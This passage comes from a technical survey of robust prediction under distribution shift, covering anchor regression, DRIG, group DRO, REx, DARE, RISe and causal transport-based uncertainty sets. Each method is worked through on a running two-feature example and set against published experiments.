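Every predictor therefore has a worst-case robust risk of at least $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$ plus the smallest robust risk attainable over the seen directions. Once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold, the best predictor has no weight in the new directions, and Kostin and colleagues give its exact risk. For smaller unseen shifts, the best predictor uses some of the information in those directions.

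Anchor regression does not account for the first term. Its worst-case robust risk grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate $(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top\beta_{\text{anchor}}\|)^2$, while the best attainable rate for large unseen shifts is $C_{\ker}^2$. Pooled least squares has a rate of the same form, and the two rates are equal if all future shifts are in new directions. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit of small unseen shifts, or if it has no weight in the new directions. Kostin and colleagues report analogous results for DRIG.

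In the running example, a shift in $X_1$ moves both features equally, so $\mathcal{S}$ is the direction $(1,1)$ and the new direction is $(1,-1)$. The data determine $\beta^{\mathcal{S}} = (0.5, 0.5)$, and $C = 1$ gives $C_{\ker} \approx 0.71$. Anchor regression returns equal weights, which have no component in the new direction, so it happens to attain the lower bound. But if a more precise laboratory reduces the variance of $N_2$ from 1 to $\tfrac13$, anchor regression returns $0.25X_1 + 0.75X_2$ for every $\gamma$. Its risk grows at the rate 1.125, compared with a best attainable rate of 0.5.

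These figures depend on the units of the features, as the radius of a Wasserstein ball does, because both $C$ and the new directions are defined using Euclidean length. Choosing $C$ requires a guess about causal effects that cannot be tested with the training data, but the guess is explicit, whereas anchor regression and DRIG implicitly assume that nothing moves in a new direction.

### A guarantee for nonlinear predictors

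All the results so far concern linear predictors, but the penalties do not require linearity. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends the anchor method to gradient-boosted trees, and any model can be trained to minimise the DRIG objective. However, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the DRIG theorem does not extend to nonlinear predictors, because a larger second moment of the noise does not necessarily increase their error.

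For example, a rule could predict $X_2$ when the reading lies between $-3$ and 3, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, its loss is about 3.6 at a shift of 2, but only about 2 at a shift of 10, where it almost always predicts 0. A penalty computed from an environment with a shift of 10 would miss the higher loss at a shift of 2.

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, get around the problem by placing all the nonlinearity in the features. They assume an unknown function $\phi^*$ that turns the $d$ recorded features into $k \le d$ latent variables, such that these variables and the target follow a linear model,

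$$\begin{pmatrix} \phi^*(X^e) \\ Y^e \end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} \phi^*(X^e) \\ Y^e \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + \delta^e.$$

The shift $\delta^e$ is independent of the noise and absent in a reference environment. $\phi^*$ and $B$ are the same in training and at test time. Suppose, for example, that the laboratory reports $X_2^3$ instead of $X_2$. A shift of 2 in $X_2$ then changes the report by an amount that depends on $X_2$, but taking the cube root restores the running example.

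The method first trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the features into latent variables and a decoder network generates features from them. Training makes the generated features match the distribution of the real ones. A third network takes the environment label and pushes the latent variables in each environment towards a normal distribution. The method then centres the latent variables and the target on their means in the reference environment, and uses DRIG to fit a linear predictor of the target from the latent variables.

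The encoder can at best recover the latent variables up to an affine transformation, that is, multiplication by an invertible matrix and addition of a constant. Sola and colleagues base this on earlier theorems, which assume, for instance, that the latent variables follow a mixture of normal distributions and that the map from latent variables to features is piecewise affine and, apart from limited exceptions, one-to-one. Centring removes the constant, and the coefficients of the linear predictor can undo the matrix. The DRIG objective on the learned variables therefore equals the worst-case loss over shifts in the true ones, with the same bound on second moments as in the linear case.

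A further theorem states that the resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case loss among all square-integrable functions of the features, not only those linear in the latent variables. It requires the noise and shifts to have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and the multivariate $t$. It also restricts the mean of the shift so that the best prediction after the shift needs no added constant. Shifts with mean zero satisfy this condition. A constant shift of 2 in $X_2$ violates it, although the bound on the predictor's own loss still holds for that shift.

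The reason is easy to see for normal distributions. The set contains a mean-zero normal shift whose second moment equals the bound, and this shift is the worst case for every predictor that is linear in the latent variables. Under this shift, the best predictor of the target is linear in those variables, so no other function has a lower loss. For other elliptical distributions, the proof needs more care than the theorem suggests, because it treats the sum of noise and shift as elliptical, and the sum of independent elliptical vectors need not be elliptical.

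Sola and colleagues tested whether this assumption matters in a simulation with two latent variables, ten recorded features and a polynomial map between them. They drew the test data from a chi-square distribution, which is not elliptical, and saw no marked loss of performance relative to ERM. They suggest that the assumption could be relaxed.

The linear model in the latent space is harder to relax. The guarantee requires an encoder that recovers the latent variables up to an affine transformation, but an encoder learned from a finite sample does so only approximately. As in DRIG, increasing $\gamma$ does not extend the set to latent directions that did not vary in training. The set also contains only shifts in the latent variables, so it excludes, at every $\gamma$, a new scanner that changes how those variables appear in the recorded features.

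## Sets built from several training environments without a causal graph

Anchor regression and DRIG need a linear causal model to turn differences between training environments into an uncertainty set. Other methods use the same environment labels without assuming which variable causes which. They either recombine the training environments or are designed to undo the differences between them.

### Mixtures of the training environments

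Suppose the training data come from $K$ environments with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_K$, and let $L_e(h)$ be the expected loss of predictor $h$ in environment $e$. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, guards against every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{mix}} = \Big\{\sum_e q_e P_e \;:\; q_e \ge 0,\; \sum_e q_e = 1\Big\}.$$

The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the losses in the environments, so

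$$\sum_e q_e L_e(h) \;\le\; \max_e L_e(h)\,\sum_e q_e \;=\; \max_e L_e(h).$$

Putting all the weight on the worst training environment attains the bound, so the robust risk equals the loss in that environment. Including mixtures in the set does not increase this risk.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, chose this set to avoid the pessimism of divergence balls. Mixtures of $K$ environments vary in at most $K-1$ directions, however many features there are. If the smallest environment supplies a share $p$ of the data, no mixture multiplies the frequency of any outcome by more than $1/p$. The set therefore lies inside the CVaR set with $\alpha = p$. It is usually far smaller, because mixtures can't give extra weight to the hard cases within an environment.

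Suppose that, in the running example, two hospitals shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$. A predictor's loss depends only on the square of the shift, so it is the same in both hospitals. Group DRO therefore returns the pooled least-squares predictor, $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$, which has loss 1.0 at a shift of 2. The mean squared shift is 1 in every mixture of the two hospitals, so no mixture represents a laboratory whose readings are 2 too high.

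Dividing the training data into finer groups gives a larger uncertainty set. Sagawa and colleagues form a group for each combination of the target and an attribute they suspect is misleadingly correlated with it. Their Waterbirds data combine photographs of birds with new backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, the set includes mixtures that are mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where a predictor that relies on the background does badly. As in the grouping method of Hu and colleagues, someone has to define the groups in advance.

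A large neural network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues found that both methods had a test accuracy of 41.1 per cent in the worst group, although average accuracy was about 95 per cent. They then raised the penalty on the network's weights until it could no longer fit the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy became 37.8 per cent for ERM and 86.7 per cent for group DRO, while group DRO's average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

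### Weights below zero

Mixtures never go beyond the training environments. REx, the method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020), extends the set by allowing negative weights, down to $-\kappa$ each, as long as all the weights sum to one. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) studies both mixtures (interpolation) and combinations with negative weights (extrapolation).

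To find the worst weights, give every environment the minimum, $-\kappa$. This leaves a total of $1 + K\kappa$ to hand out, and the opponent gives all of it to the environment with the largest loss. The objective, which Rosenfeld and colleagues state as a proposition, is

$$\min_h \Big\{ (1+K\kappa)\max_e L_e(h) \;-\; \kappa\sum_e L_e(h) \Big\}.$$

It equals the worst loss plus $K\kappa$ times the gap between the worst loss and the average loss. At $\kappa = 0$ it is group DRO. As $\kappa$ grows, it forces the losses in all environments to be equal, even if this means doing worse where prediction is easy. Krueger and colleagues also propose a version that penalises the variance of the losses,

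$$\min_h \Big\{ \sum_e L_e(h) + \nu\, \text{Var}\big(L_1(h), \dots, L_K(h)\big) \Big\},$$

and they found it more stable to train. It reduces to ERM with equally weighted environments at $\nu = 0$, and it too enforces equal losses as $\nu$ grows.

For the hospitals with shifts of $+1$ and $-1$, REx gives the same answer as group DRO for every $\kappa$, because the gap between their losses is always zero. Anchor regression works on these data because it penalises the mean residuals.

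Now let one hospital have no shift and the other a shift of 1. The second has the larger loss, by $b^2$. With weights down to $-3$, the objective is

$$4L_1 - 3L_0 = (1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2 + 4b^2,$$

which is exactly the loss at a shift of 2. Its minimiser is $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, with loss 0.833. For comparison, the variance version reaches this predictor at $\nu = 504$, a number with no obvious relation to the size of the shift.

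REx succeeds here only because the rule has no intercept. If the rule may add a constant, the constant $-b/2$ makes the two losses equal for every $b$, and REx again does nothing to reduce the weight on $X_2$.

| Shifts of $X_2$ in training | Method | Predictor | Loss at a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ and $-1$ | Group DRO | $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$ | 1.0 |
| $+1$ and $-1$ | REx, any $\kappa$ | $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$ | 1.0 |
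| 0 and 1 | Group DRO | $\tfrac23X_1 + \tfrac13X_2$ | 1.0 |
| 0 and 1 | REx, $\kappa = 3$ | $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ | 0.833 |
| 0 and 1 | REx with intercept, any $\kappa$ | $0.56X_1 + 0.44X_2 - 0.22$ | 0.95 |

The weighted combination $4P_1 - 3P_0$ matches a shift of 2 only in its second moments. It isn't a probability distribution, because its density is negative wherever $X_2 - Y$ is below about 0.21. The usual formulas give $X_2 - Y$ a mean of 4 and a variance of $-11$ under this combination. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their set can contain such objects, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest thinking of REx as reweighting losses instead of distributions. The REx objective can also be nonconvex, because it subtracts convex functions.

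Sometimes the extrapolation does give a real distribution. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, a digit's colour predicts its class with 80 per cent accuracy in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. Shape predicts it with at most 75 per cent accuracy. Colour therefore predicts the class better than shape in every mixture of the two environments, so dropping colour would not improve the group DRO objective. In the test environment, colour is right only 10 per cent of the time. Weights of 8 and $-7$ on the two training environments produce this distribution, since $8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$. Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 22.3 per cent for group DRO and 68.7 per cent for the variance version of REx.

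### Equal losses and noisy environments

REx can recover causal coefficients without a graph. Krueger and colleagues consider a linear model in which the training environments include three different fixed values for each feature. A wrong coefficient makes the loss a non-constant quadratic function of the fixed value. Such a function can take the same value at most twice, so equal losses at all three fixed values rule out the wrong coefficient. The number of environments needed grows only linearly with the number of features, but the noise in $Y$ has to be the same in every environment.

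Unequal noise can make REx rely more on a variable that shifts between environments. Suppose one hospital shifts the laboratory reading $X_2$ by 1, while the other does not shift it but records the disease less precisely, which adds independent noise of variance 1 to the recorded target. The losses then exceed the unshifted loss $L_0$ by $b^2$ and by 1 respectively. No predictor can remove the recording noise, but $b = 1$ makes the two losses equal. With $\kappa = 3$, REx chooses $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so it predicts from the laboratory reading alone. At a shift of 2 this predictor has loss 5, compared with 1.16 for pooled least squares. Krueger and colleagues note that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could explain, so it may predict equally badly in every environment. They confirmed this in simulations in which the noise differed between environments.

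### Repeated shifts and the regret of ERM

In the minimax problem, each player chooses only once. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic when environments keep arriving and are not chosen adversarially. They instead study a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, the opponent picks weights on a fixed list of environments, and the learner incurs the weighted loss and can then update. They measure success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor or falls below it.

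If the opponent may use only mixtures, the losses are smooth and strongly convex, and no predictor is optimal in all environments at once, then the worst-case regret of every algorithm grows at least like $\log T$. ERM, which in each round plays the predictor with the smallest total loss over all previous rounds, attains this rate, so it is minimax-optimal for regret up to constant factors.

Negative weights make the game much harder, because an opponent who reacts to the learner can then force regret proportional to $T$. If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{T}$, and ERM with a random perturbation attains it. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard in this case, and the perturbed ERM needs a subroutine that can minimise non-convex functions.

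ERM can still have a larger worst-case loss than group DRO. Suppose that $X_2$ shifts by 2 in one year out of ten and does not shift in the others. ERM over many such years gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.42 and has an average loss of 0.58, but its loss in the years with a shift is 1.21. Group DRO on the two kinds of year gives $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, with an average loss of 0.73 and a loss of 0.83 in the years with a shift. Someone who can tolerate a bad year and retrain afterwards should prefer ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues still recommend the one-round problem for applications where a single failure is fatal. Because ERM is optimal in their game but often fails in practice, they also suspect that reweighting environments is a poor model of how new domains differ from old ones.

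### Environments as transformations of a shared representation

In Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, the same authors replace reweighting by a different model of shift. Each environment transforms a shared set of latent variables $\epsilon$ in its own way. In the regression version,

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + b_e, \qquad Y = \beta^{*\top}\epsilon + \eta, \qquad X = A_e\,\epsilon,$$

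where $\epsilon_0$ has mean zero and identity covariance, and $\eta$ is independent noise. The vector $b_e$ and the matrix $A_e$ may differ between environments, but the relation between $\epsilon$ and $Y$ may not.

Suppose two laboratories report the same measurement, but one uses units that make every number twice as large. The right coefficient then differs between them, so a method that requires one rule for the raw feature has to discard the measurement. Domain-Adjusted Regression, or DARE, converts the units instead. With several features, the corresponding step is whitening. DARE subtracts each environment's feature mean $\mu_e$ and multiplies by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the feature covariance, so that the features have mean zero and identity covariance in every environment. Whitening alone recovers $\epsilon_0$ only up to a rotation, and a further assumption on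 the matrices $A_e$ removes this ambiguity.

At test time the mean of the new environment is unknown. DARE therefore accepts only predictors for which the means make no difference:

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(X-\mu_e) - Y\big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e = 0 \text{ for every } e.$$

Under the model, the solution is $\beta^*$ minus its components along the directions in which the environment means vary. The new environment's covariance is also unknown, so DARE substitutes a guess based on the training environments.

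For the hospitals with shifts of $+1$ and $-1$, the constraint sets the coefficient of $X_2$ to zero, and DARE returns the causal predictor. If a softer penalty replaced the constraint, DARE would have the same objective as anchor regression, its causal counterpart. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this holds when all environments have the same feature covariance and a target mean of zero, as they do here.

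The corresponding uncertainty set allows any change in directions in which the training means already vary, apart from an overall limit $\rho$ on the length of the new mean $b_{e'}$. In new directions it allows only limited changes. The error in the guessed covariance must leave the true coefficients more accurate there than a prediction of zero, and a constant $B$ limits how much the error mixes new directions with old ones. The theorem gives the largest excess risk of DARE, the mean squared difference between its prediction and $\beta^{*\top}\epsilon$, as

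$$(1+\rho^2)\big(\|\beta^*\|^2 + 2B\,\|\beta^*_{\text{stable}}\|\,\|\beta^*_{\text{varying}}\|\big),$$

where the last two vectors are the parts of $\beta^*$ in the directions where the means stay the same and where they vary.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is minimax-optimal over this set, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A predictor that always returns zero has an excess risk of at most $(1+\rho^2)\|\beta^*\|^2$. This bound equals DARE's when $B = 0$ and is smaller when $B$ and both parts of $\beta^*$ are positive, so in the second case DARE is not optimal if the zero predictor is allowed. The set is so permissive because the opponent can shrink the features almost to nothing, which leaves no usable signal for a rule fixed in advance.

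DARE is therefore useful mainly when the guess is good. In an example with a single reading $X = s\epsilon$ and target $Y = \epsilon + \eta$, the training scales $s$ are 1 and 2, and the guess for the test scale is 1.5. If the test scale is 2, DARE's excess risk is 0.11, compared with 1 for ignoring the reading. DARE's excess risk reaches 1 only at a scale of 3, where the uncertainty set ends. With unlabelled data from the test environment, one could estimate the scale instead of guessing it, without retraining.

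### What a linear classifier can do with frozen features

The model assumes that a linear map can undo each environment's transformation. This is implausible for raw images but less so for the features that a trained network computes from them. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether such features are good enough. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM on several environments, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer as a linear classifier on data from both the training environments and the test environment, excluding the test images used for scoring.

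The refitted classifier was about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods, which had no test-environment data. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all the environments, but fell about 5 points short on a few environments. The same refitting did not work well on features from a network that had not been trained with ERM on the training environments, so the large number of features alone does not explain the gain.

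The experiment shows that ERM kept the information needed in the new environment, and that much of the error therefore came from the last layer. It does not show that the better last layer can be found without labelled test data. In the running example, subtracting 1 from the least-squares prediction would correct for a shift of 2, but that constant cannot be estimated from data with $d = 0$. DARE, which uses no test data, scored about 3 points higher than ERM on Office-Home, one of the image collections in the study.

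## Sets that bound interventions by a divergence or transport cost

Without environment labels, the training data contain no record of which shifts to expect. We can then use a causal graph to determine which mechanisms may change and a divergence to limit how far they may change. Singh and colleagues developed this combination and named it RISe (Robustness with Intersection Sets).

### The intersection set

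Let $W$ be the variables that a selection node points to. The uncertainty set of RISe is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\cap}(\rho) = \big\{Q : Q = P_0(\,\cdot \mid do(W \sim \nu)),\; D(\nu \,\|\, P_0(W)) \le \rho\big\},$$

where $do(W \sim \nu)$ is the intervention that gives $W$ the new distribution $\nu$. If $W$ is age, the ages of patients may differ between a city and a rural hospital, but only up to a limit.

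RISe needs two assumptions. The graph must have no cycles and no unmeasured common causes, and the variables in $W$ must have no causes except the selection node. The joint distribution then splits into the distribution of $W$ and the distribution of everything else given $W$, and the intervention replaces only the first part:

$$Q = \nu(W)\,P_0(\text{everything else} \mid W).$$

So a bounded intervention on $W$ is equivalent to a bounded change in the marginal distribution of $W$. This is the main proposition of Singh and colleagues, and it makes the problem solvable because the right-hand side contains no causal quantity and the training distribution determines the robust risk. The equation would fail if $W$ and $Y$ had a hidden common cause, because the training data would mix the effect of $W$ with that of the hidden cause, while an intervention on $W$ would separate them.

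The density ratio of $Q$ to $P_0$ is $\nu(W)/P_0(W)$, which depends only on $W$. Every $f$-divergence between the joint distributions therefore equals the same divergence between the two distributions of $W$. So the set is the intersection of a divergence ball with the set of arbitrary interventions on $W$.

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues cap the density ratio at $1/\alpha$, as in CVaR. The opponent then picks the worst subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$, but may select people only by their value of $W$. The robust risk is

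$$\inf_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell \mid W] - \eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The threshold $\eta$ applies here to the average loss at each value of $W$, rather than to each individual loss as in ordinary CVaR, so the opponent cannot construct a new hospital by selecting the patients whose outcomes were unpredictable.

John Duchi, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Hongseok Namkoong had proposed the same set in 2019 for covariate shift, without the causal interpretation. Singh and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent and use the earlier estimator. The inner average is hard to estimate when $W$ is continuous, because hardly any two examples share a value of $W$. Duchi and colleagues assume that the average loss varies smoothly with $W$ and obtain an upper bound on the robust risk. Computing the bound requires solving a convex problem with one extra variable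 for every ordered pair of training examples, or four million for 2,000 examples.

In the running example, $X_1$ is the only variable without a cause, so RISe can cover only changes in the distribution of the risk factor. The average loss of $aX_1 + bX_2$ at a given $X_1$ is

$$(1-a-b)^2X_1^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2.$$

For least squares this is 0.5 at every $X_1$, so its robust risk is 0.5 at every radius, and no linear predictor does better. The shift of 2 in $X_2$ violates the second assumption because the laboratory reading has a cause.

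If $W$ is among the features, RISe guards only against covariate shift. Under squared loss and with unlimited data, it can then improve on ERM only if the model is too simple to represent the conditional mean of $Y$ given the features. Singh and colleagues make the related point that, when no feature is an effect of $Y$ and the model is correctly specified, ERM, RISe and the causal method all have the same solution.

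### RISe in experiments

Singh and colleagues deliberately used too simple a model in their regression experiment. A cause $X_c$ lies around $-4$ in one group and around 4 in the other, the target is $0.125X_c^2$ plus noise, and a second feature $X_e$ is an effect of the target. They fitted linear models without an intercept to 2,000 examples. The target is about 2 near both group centres, so a line through the origin in $X_c$ needs a negative slope for one group and a positive slope for the other. The group with negative $X_c$ was a minority in training, and its share in the test sets rose from 20 to 90 per cent.

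ERM had the lowest error when the test set resembled the training set, but its error grew with the shift. RISe with a bounded change in $X_c$ had a low error at every shift. Its error was higher when the uncertainty set also allowed changes in $X_e$, and a ball over all the variables did worse still. The causal predictor, a line in $X_c$ alone, had the highest error, which rose as the minority grew. Its guarantee assumes that the model can represent $0.125X_c^2$, which a line cannot.

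Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the smoothness constant and the size of the set separately for each method on each test environment. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in practice, but did it to compare each method at its best. The experiment therefore shows that a good set size exists for RISe, but not that it can be found from the training data alone.

The other experiments evaluate a fixed treatment policy instead of training a predictor. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate the average outcome under another. RISe first reweights the recorded outcomes by how much more or less often the new policy would choose each treatment than the old one. It then takes the worst average over bounded changes in the patient population.

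On simulated data, with $\alpha = 0.8$, RISe gave the best estimates for moderate shifts. The plain average was better when the population hardly changed, and the joint ball was better when it changed a lot. Singh and colleagues also used records of 5,528 patients taking warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies from person to person. Their dosing policy was less accurate for patients of unknown race, and they raised these patients' share of the test data by removing others. RISe estimated the policy's accuracy with a smaller squared error than importance weighting, which corrects only for the change of policy. The squared error was around 0.1 for the plain average and around 0.7 for the joint ball.

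Sequential decisions allow a weaker form of the second assumption. The next state depends on the current state and action, so RISe builds a separate set for each state-action pair and bounds only the part of the transition that may change. In a six-by-six gridworld, an agent moving at random may slip towards a cliff, and its state includes a second feature that is pure noise.

| Simulator | $\alpha$ | No robustness | Joint ball | RISe |
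|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.4 | −1136 | −1448 | −1416 |
| Gridworld | 0.8 | −1136 | −1222 | −1191 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.8 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

Leaving the noise feature out of the set raises the gridworld estimate by about 32 at both levels, 0.4 and 0.8. This increase is a tenth of the joint ball's reduction at 0.4, the stricter level, and more than a third at 0.8.

In the sepsis simulator, which has 1,440 states, discharge from intensive care counts as 1 and death as −1, so the joint ball's estimate of −0.939 is close to the worst possible value. RISe allows only the patients' glucose levels to behave differently. Its estimate is less pessimistic but less stable, with a spread of 0.148 over ten runs compared with 0.006 for the joint ball. Singh and colleagues did not compare the estimates in either simulator with the policy's value in a changed environment, so the table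 shows how pessimistic the estimates are but not how accurate.

### Bounded changes in a conditional distribution

Many changes affect variables that do have causes. Doctors order a blood test based on a patient's age and symptoms, and some hospitals order it more readily than others. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, bound such changes while keeping the patient population the same. Let $V$ be the variables whose distribution stays fixed, such as age and disease status, and $W$ the variable whose distribution given $V$ may change, such as the test order. The distribution of everything else given $V$ and $W$ also stays fixed.

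The opponent again selects a subpopulation with share $\alpha$, but must take the same share from the patients at every value of $V$. Write $\mu(V,W)$ for the average loss given both variables. The worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\eta(V) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(V,W) - \eta(V)\big)_+\Big],$$

where $\eta(V)$ is the threshold that $\mu$ exceeds for a share $\alpha$ of the patients with that value of $V$. If $V$ is empty, this is the marginal formula above. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate $\mu$ and $\eta$ by machine learning on one part of the data, evaluate them on another, and add a correction for their errors. Under their conditions, the error of the result shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ even if the errors of the two learned functions shrink more slowly. The variance grows like $1/\alpha^2$, so small subpopulations require large samples.

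A change in this conditional distribution corresponds to an intervention only if $V$ contains enough variables to adjust for common causes of $W$ and its effects. Like other reweighting methods, this one cannot add events missing from the data. For example, reweighting data from an emergency department cannot add events that happen only in intensive care.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis, using 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 reserved for evaluation. That hospital ordered a certain laboratory test for 11 per cent of patients, while a second hospital with a similar population ordered it for 23 per cent. In the worst subpopulation with a share of 0.39, the ordering rate was also 23 per cent. A standard model's estimated accuracy in that subpopulation was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital, which lay within the estimate's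 95 per cent confidence interval. Choosing the share required the second hospital's ordering rate but not its diagnoses. One pair of hospitals in the same network is limited evidence, and the real shift need not be the worst one at that ordering rate.

The worst subpopulations also show how the model fails. The smaller they are, the weaker the correlation between a test order and sepsis, so the model should do worse in hospitals that test patients indiscriminately. A second model, trained with the surgery estimator to be stable under changes in test ordering, did significantly better in worst subpopulations of 10 per cent or less.

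The method assesses a finished model, but the same kind of set can also be used to train one. Suppose that in the running example only the distribution of $X_2$ given $Y$ may change, by an average KL divergence of at most $\rho$. We use KL here instead of a cap on the density ratio because that ratio is unbounded for a shift. When $\rho \ge 1$, the set includes the intervention that replaces the laboratory's mechanism with $X_2 = N_2$, since its divergence from training is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1$. This intervention makes the reading unrelated to the disease, so the causal predictor is optimal for every such $\rho$, as it is with arbitrary interventions.

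The smallest set of this kind that contains the shift of 2 has $\rho = 2$, so its solution is $X_1$. The solution for the joint KL ball of the same radius was least squares. Restricting the change to the right mechanism corrects the order of these two predictors, but the solution discards all the information in $X_2$, even though a real shift would leave much of it intact. For least squares, the worst member of the set is roughly $X_2 = -0.19Y + 1.84N_2$, which describes a laboratory whose readings are almost unrelated to the disease.

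### Parametric robustness sets

Thams et al. (2022) use the term parametric robustness set for a set that fixes the form of the change and bounds its parameters. For the laboratory, one such set allows $X_2 = Y + N_2 + d$ with $|d| \le 2$. This is the bounded shift set from the section on anchor regression, and its solution is $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$, with loss 0.833 at $|d| = 2$. The set could also vary the slope or the noise level, each within its own limits.

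Knowing the form also lets us estimate the loss under a shift that never occurred in training. Under the normal model, a shift of $d$ multiplies the density of each training example by $e^{dN_2 - d^2/2}$, where $N_2 = X_2 - Y$ can be computed from the data. Reweighting the losses by this factor gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. At $d = 2$ the average squared weight is about 54.6, so 10,000 patients provide roughly as much information as 183 would without weights.

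For small shifts, we can expand the weight to second order:

$$L_d \approx \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell] + d\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell N_2] + \tfrac{d^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(N_2^2 - 1)].$$

All three averages come from the training distribution. In the running example the second is zero and the third is $2b^2$, so the formula gives $L_0 + b^2d^2$, which is exact for every $d$. For other losses, such as the 0-1 loss, the formula is only an approximation near $d = 0$. The calculation also assumes that the noise model is correct and that the right parameters are allowed to move. If the new laboratory changes its scale as well as its zero point, a set that varies only $d$ leaves out the change in scale.

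### Transport plans that keep the structural equations

A transport plan that moves whole data points ignores how the variables affect each other. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, let the plan move the noise terms instead. They assume additive noise,

$$X_j = f_j(\text{direct causes of } X_j) + N_j,$$

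with no cycles and no hidden common causes. Subtracting $f_j$ from the data then recovers each noise term. The plan must move each one separately, so how far $N_2$ moves may depend on $N_2$ but not on $N_1$ or $N_Y$. Finally, the original equations turn the new noise terms back into data.

Every distribution in the resulting set comes from the original equations with new, independent noises. The set therefore excludes the worst case of the ordinary Wasserstein ball, in which the features moved according to each patient's prediction error. It also excludes the new mechanism $X_2 = -Y + N_2$ at every radius, because $X_2 - Y$ would then depend on $Y$.

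Patrick Cheridito and Stephan Eckstein earlier defined a transport distance that preserves the graph but not the equations, so a large enough set based on it can include this mechanism. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that at equal radius their set lies inside the graph-based one, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball. They prefer the smaller set because a graph doesn't specify how strong each effect is. If one variable barely affects another in the training data, the graph-based set still admits distributions in which the effect is strong.

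The equations alone do not determine which noise will move. Take order 2, Euclidean distance on the noises and a radius of 2, and suppose first that only $N_2$ may move. A new distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a squared distance of at least $m^2 + (\sigma-1)^2$ from the standard normal. Within a budget of 4, the largest possible mean square is 9, at $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 3$. The robust risk is therefore

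$$(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 9b^2,$$

and the solution is $0.9X_1 + 0.1X_2$.

If all three noises can shift at the same transport cost, the best choice still has $a = 1-b$, which removes $N_1$ from the error. The remaining noises $N_Y$ and $N_2$ have weights $1-b$ and $-b$ in the error, so replacing $b$ with $1-b$ leaves the robust risk unchanged. The risk is convex, so its minimum is at $b = 0.5$, which is the least-squares solution.

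| What may change | Limit | Predictor | Robust risk | Loss at the shift of 2 in $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of $X_1$ | any KL radius | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 (outside the set) |
| Joint distribution | KL, 2 | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 3.47 | 1.5 |
| $X_2$ given $Y$ | KL, 2 | $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Constant added to $X_2$ | size 2 | $\tfrac56X_1 + \tfrac16X_2$ | 0.833 | 0.833 |
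| All three noises | Wasserstein, 2 | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Noise of $X_2$ | Wasserstein, 2 | $0.9X_1 + 0.1X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.86 |

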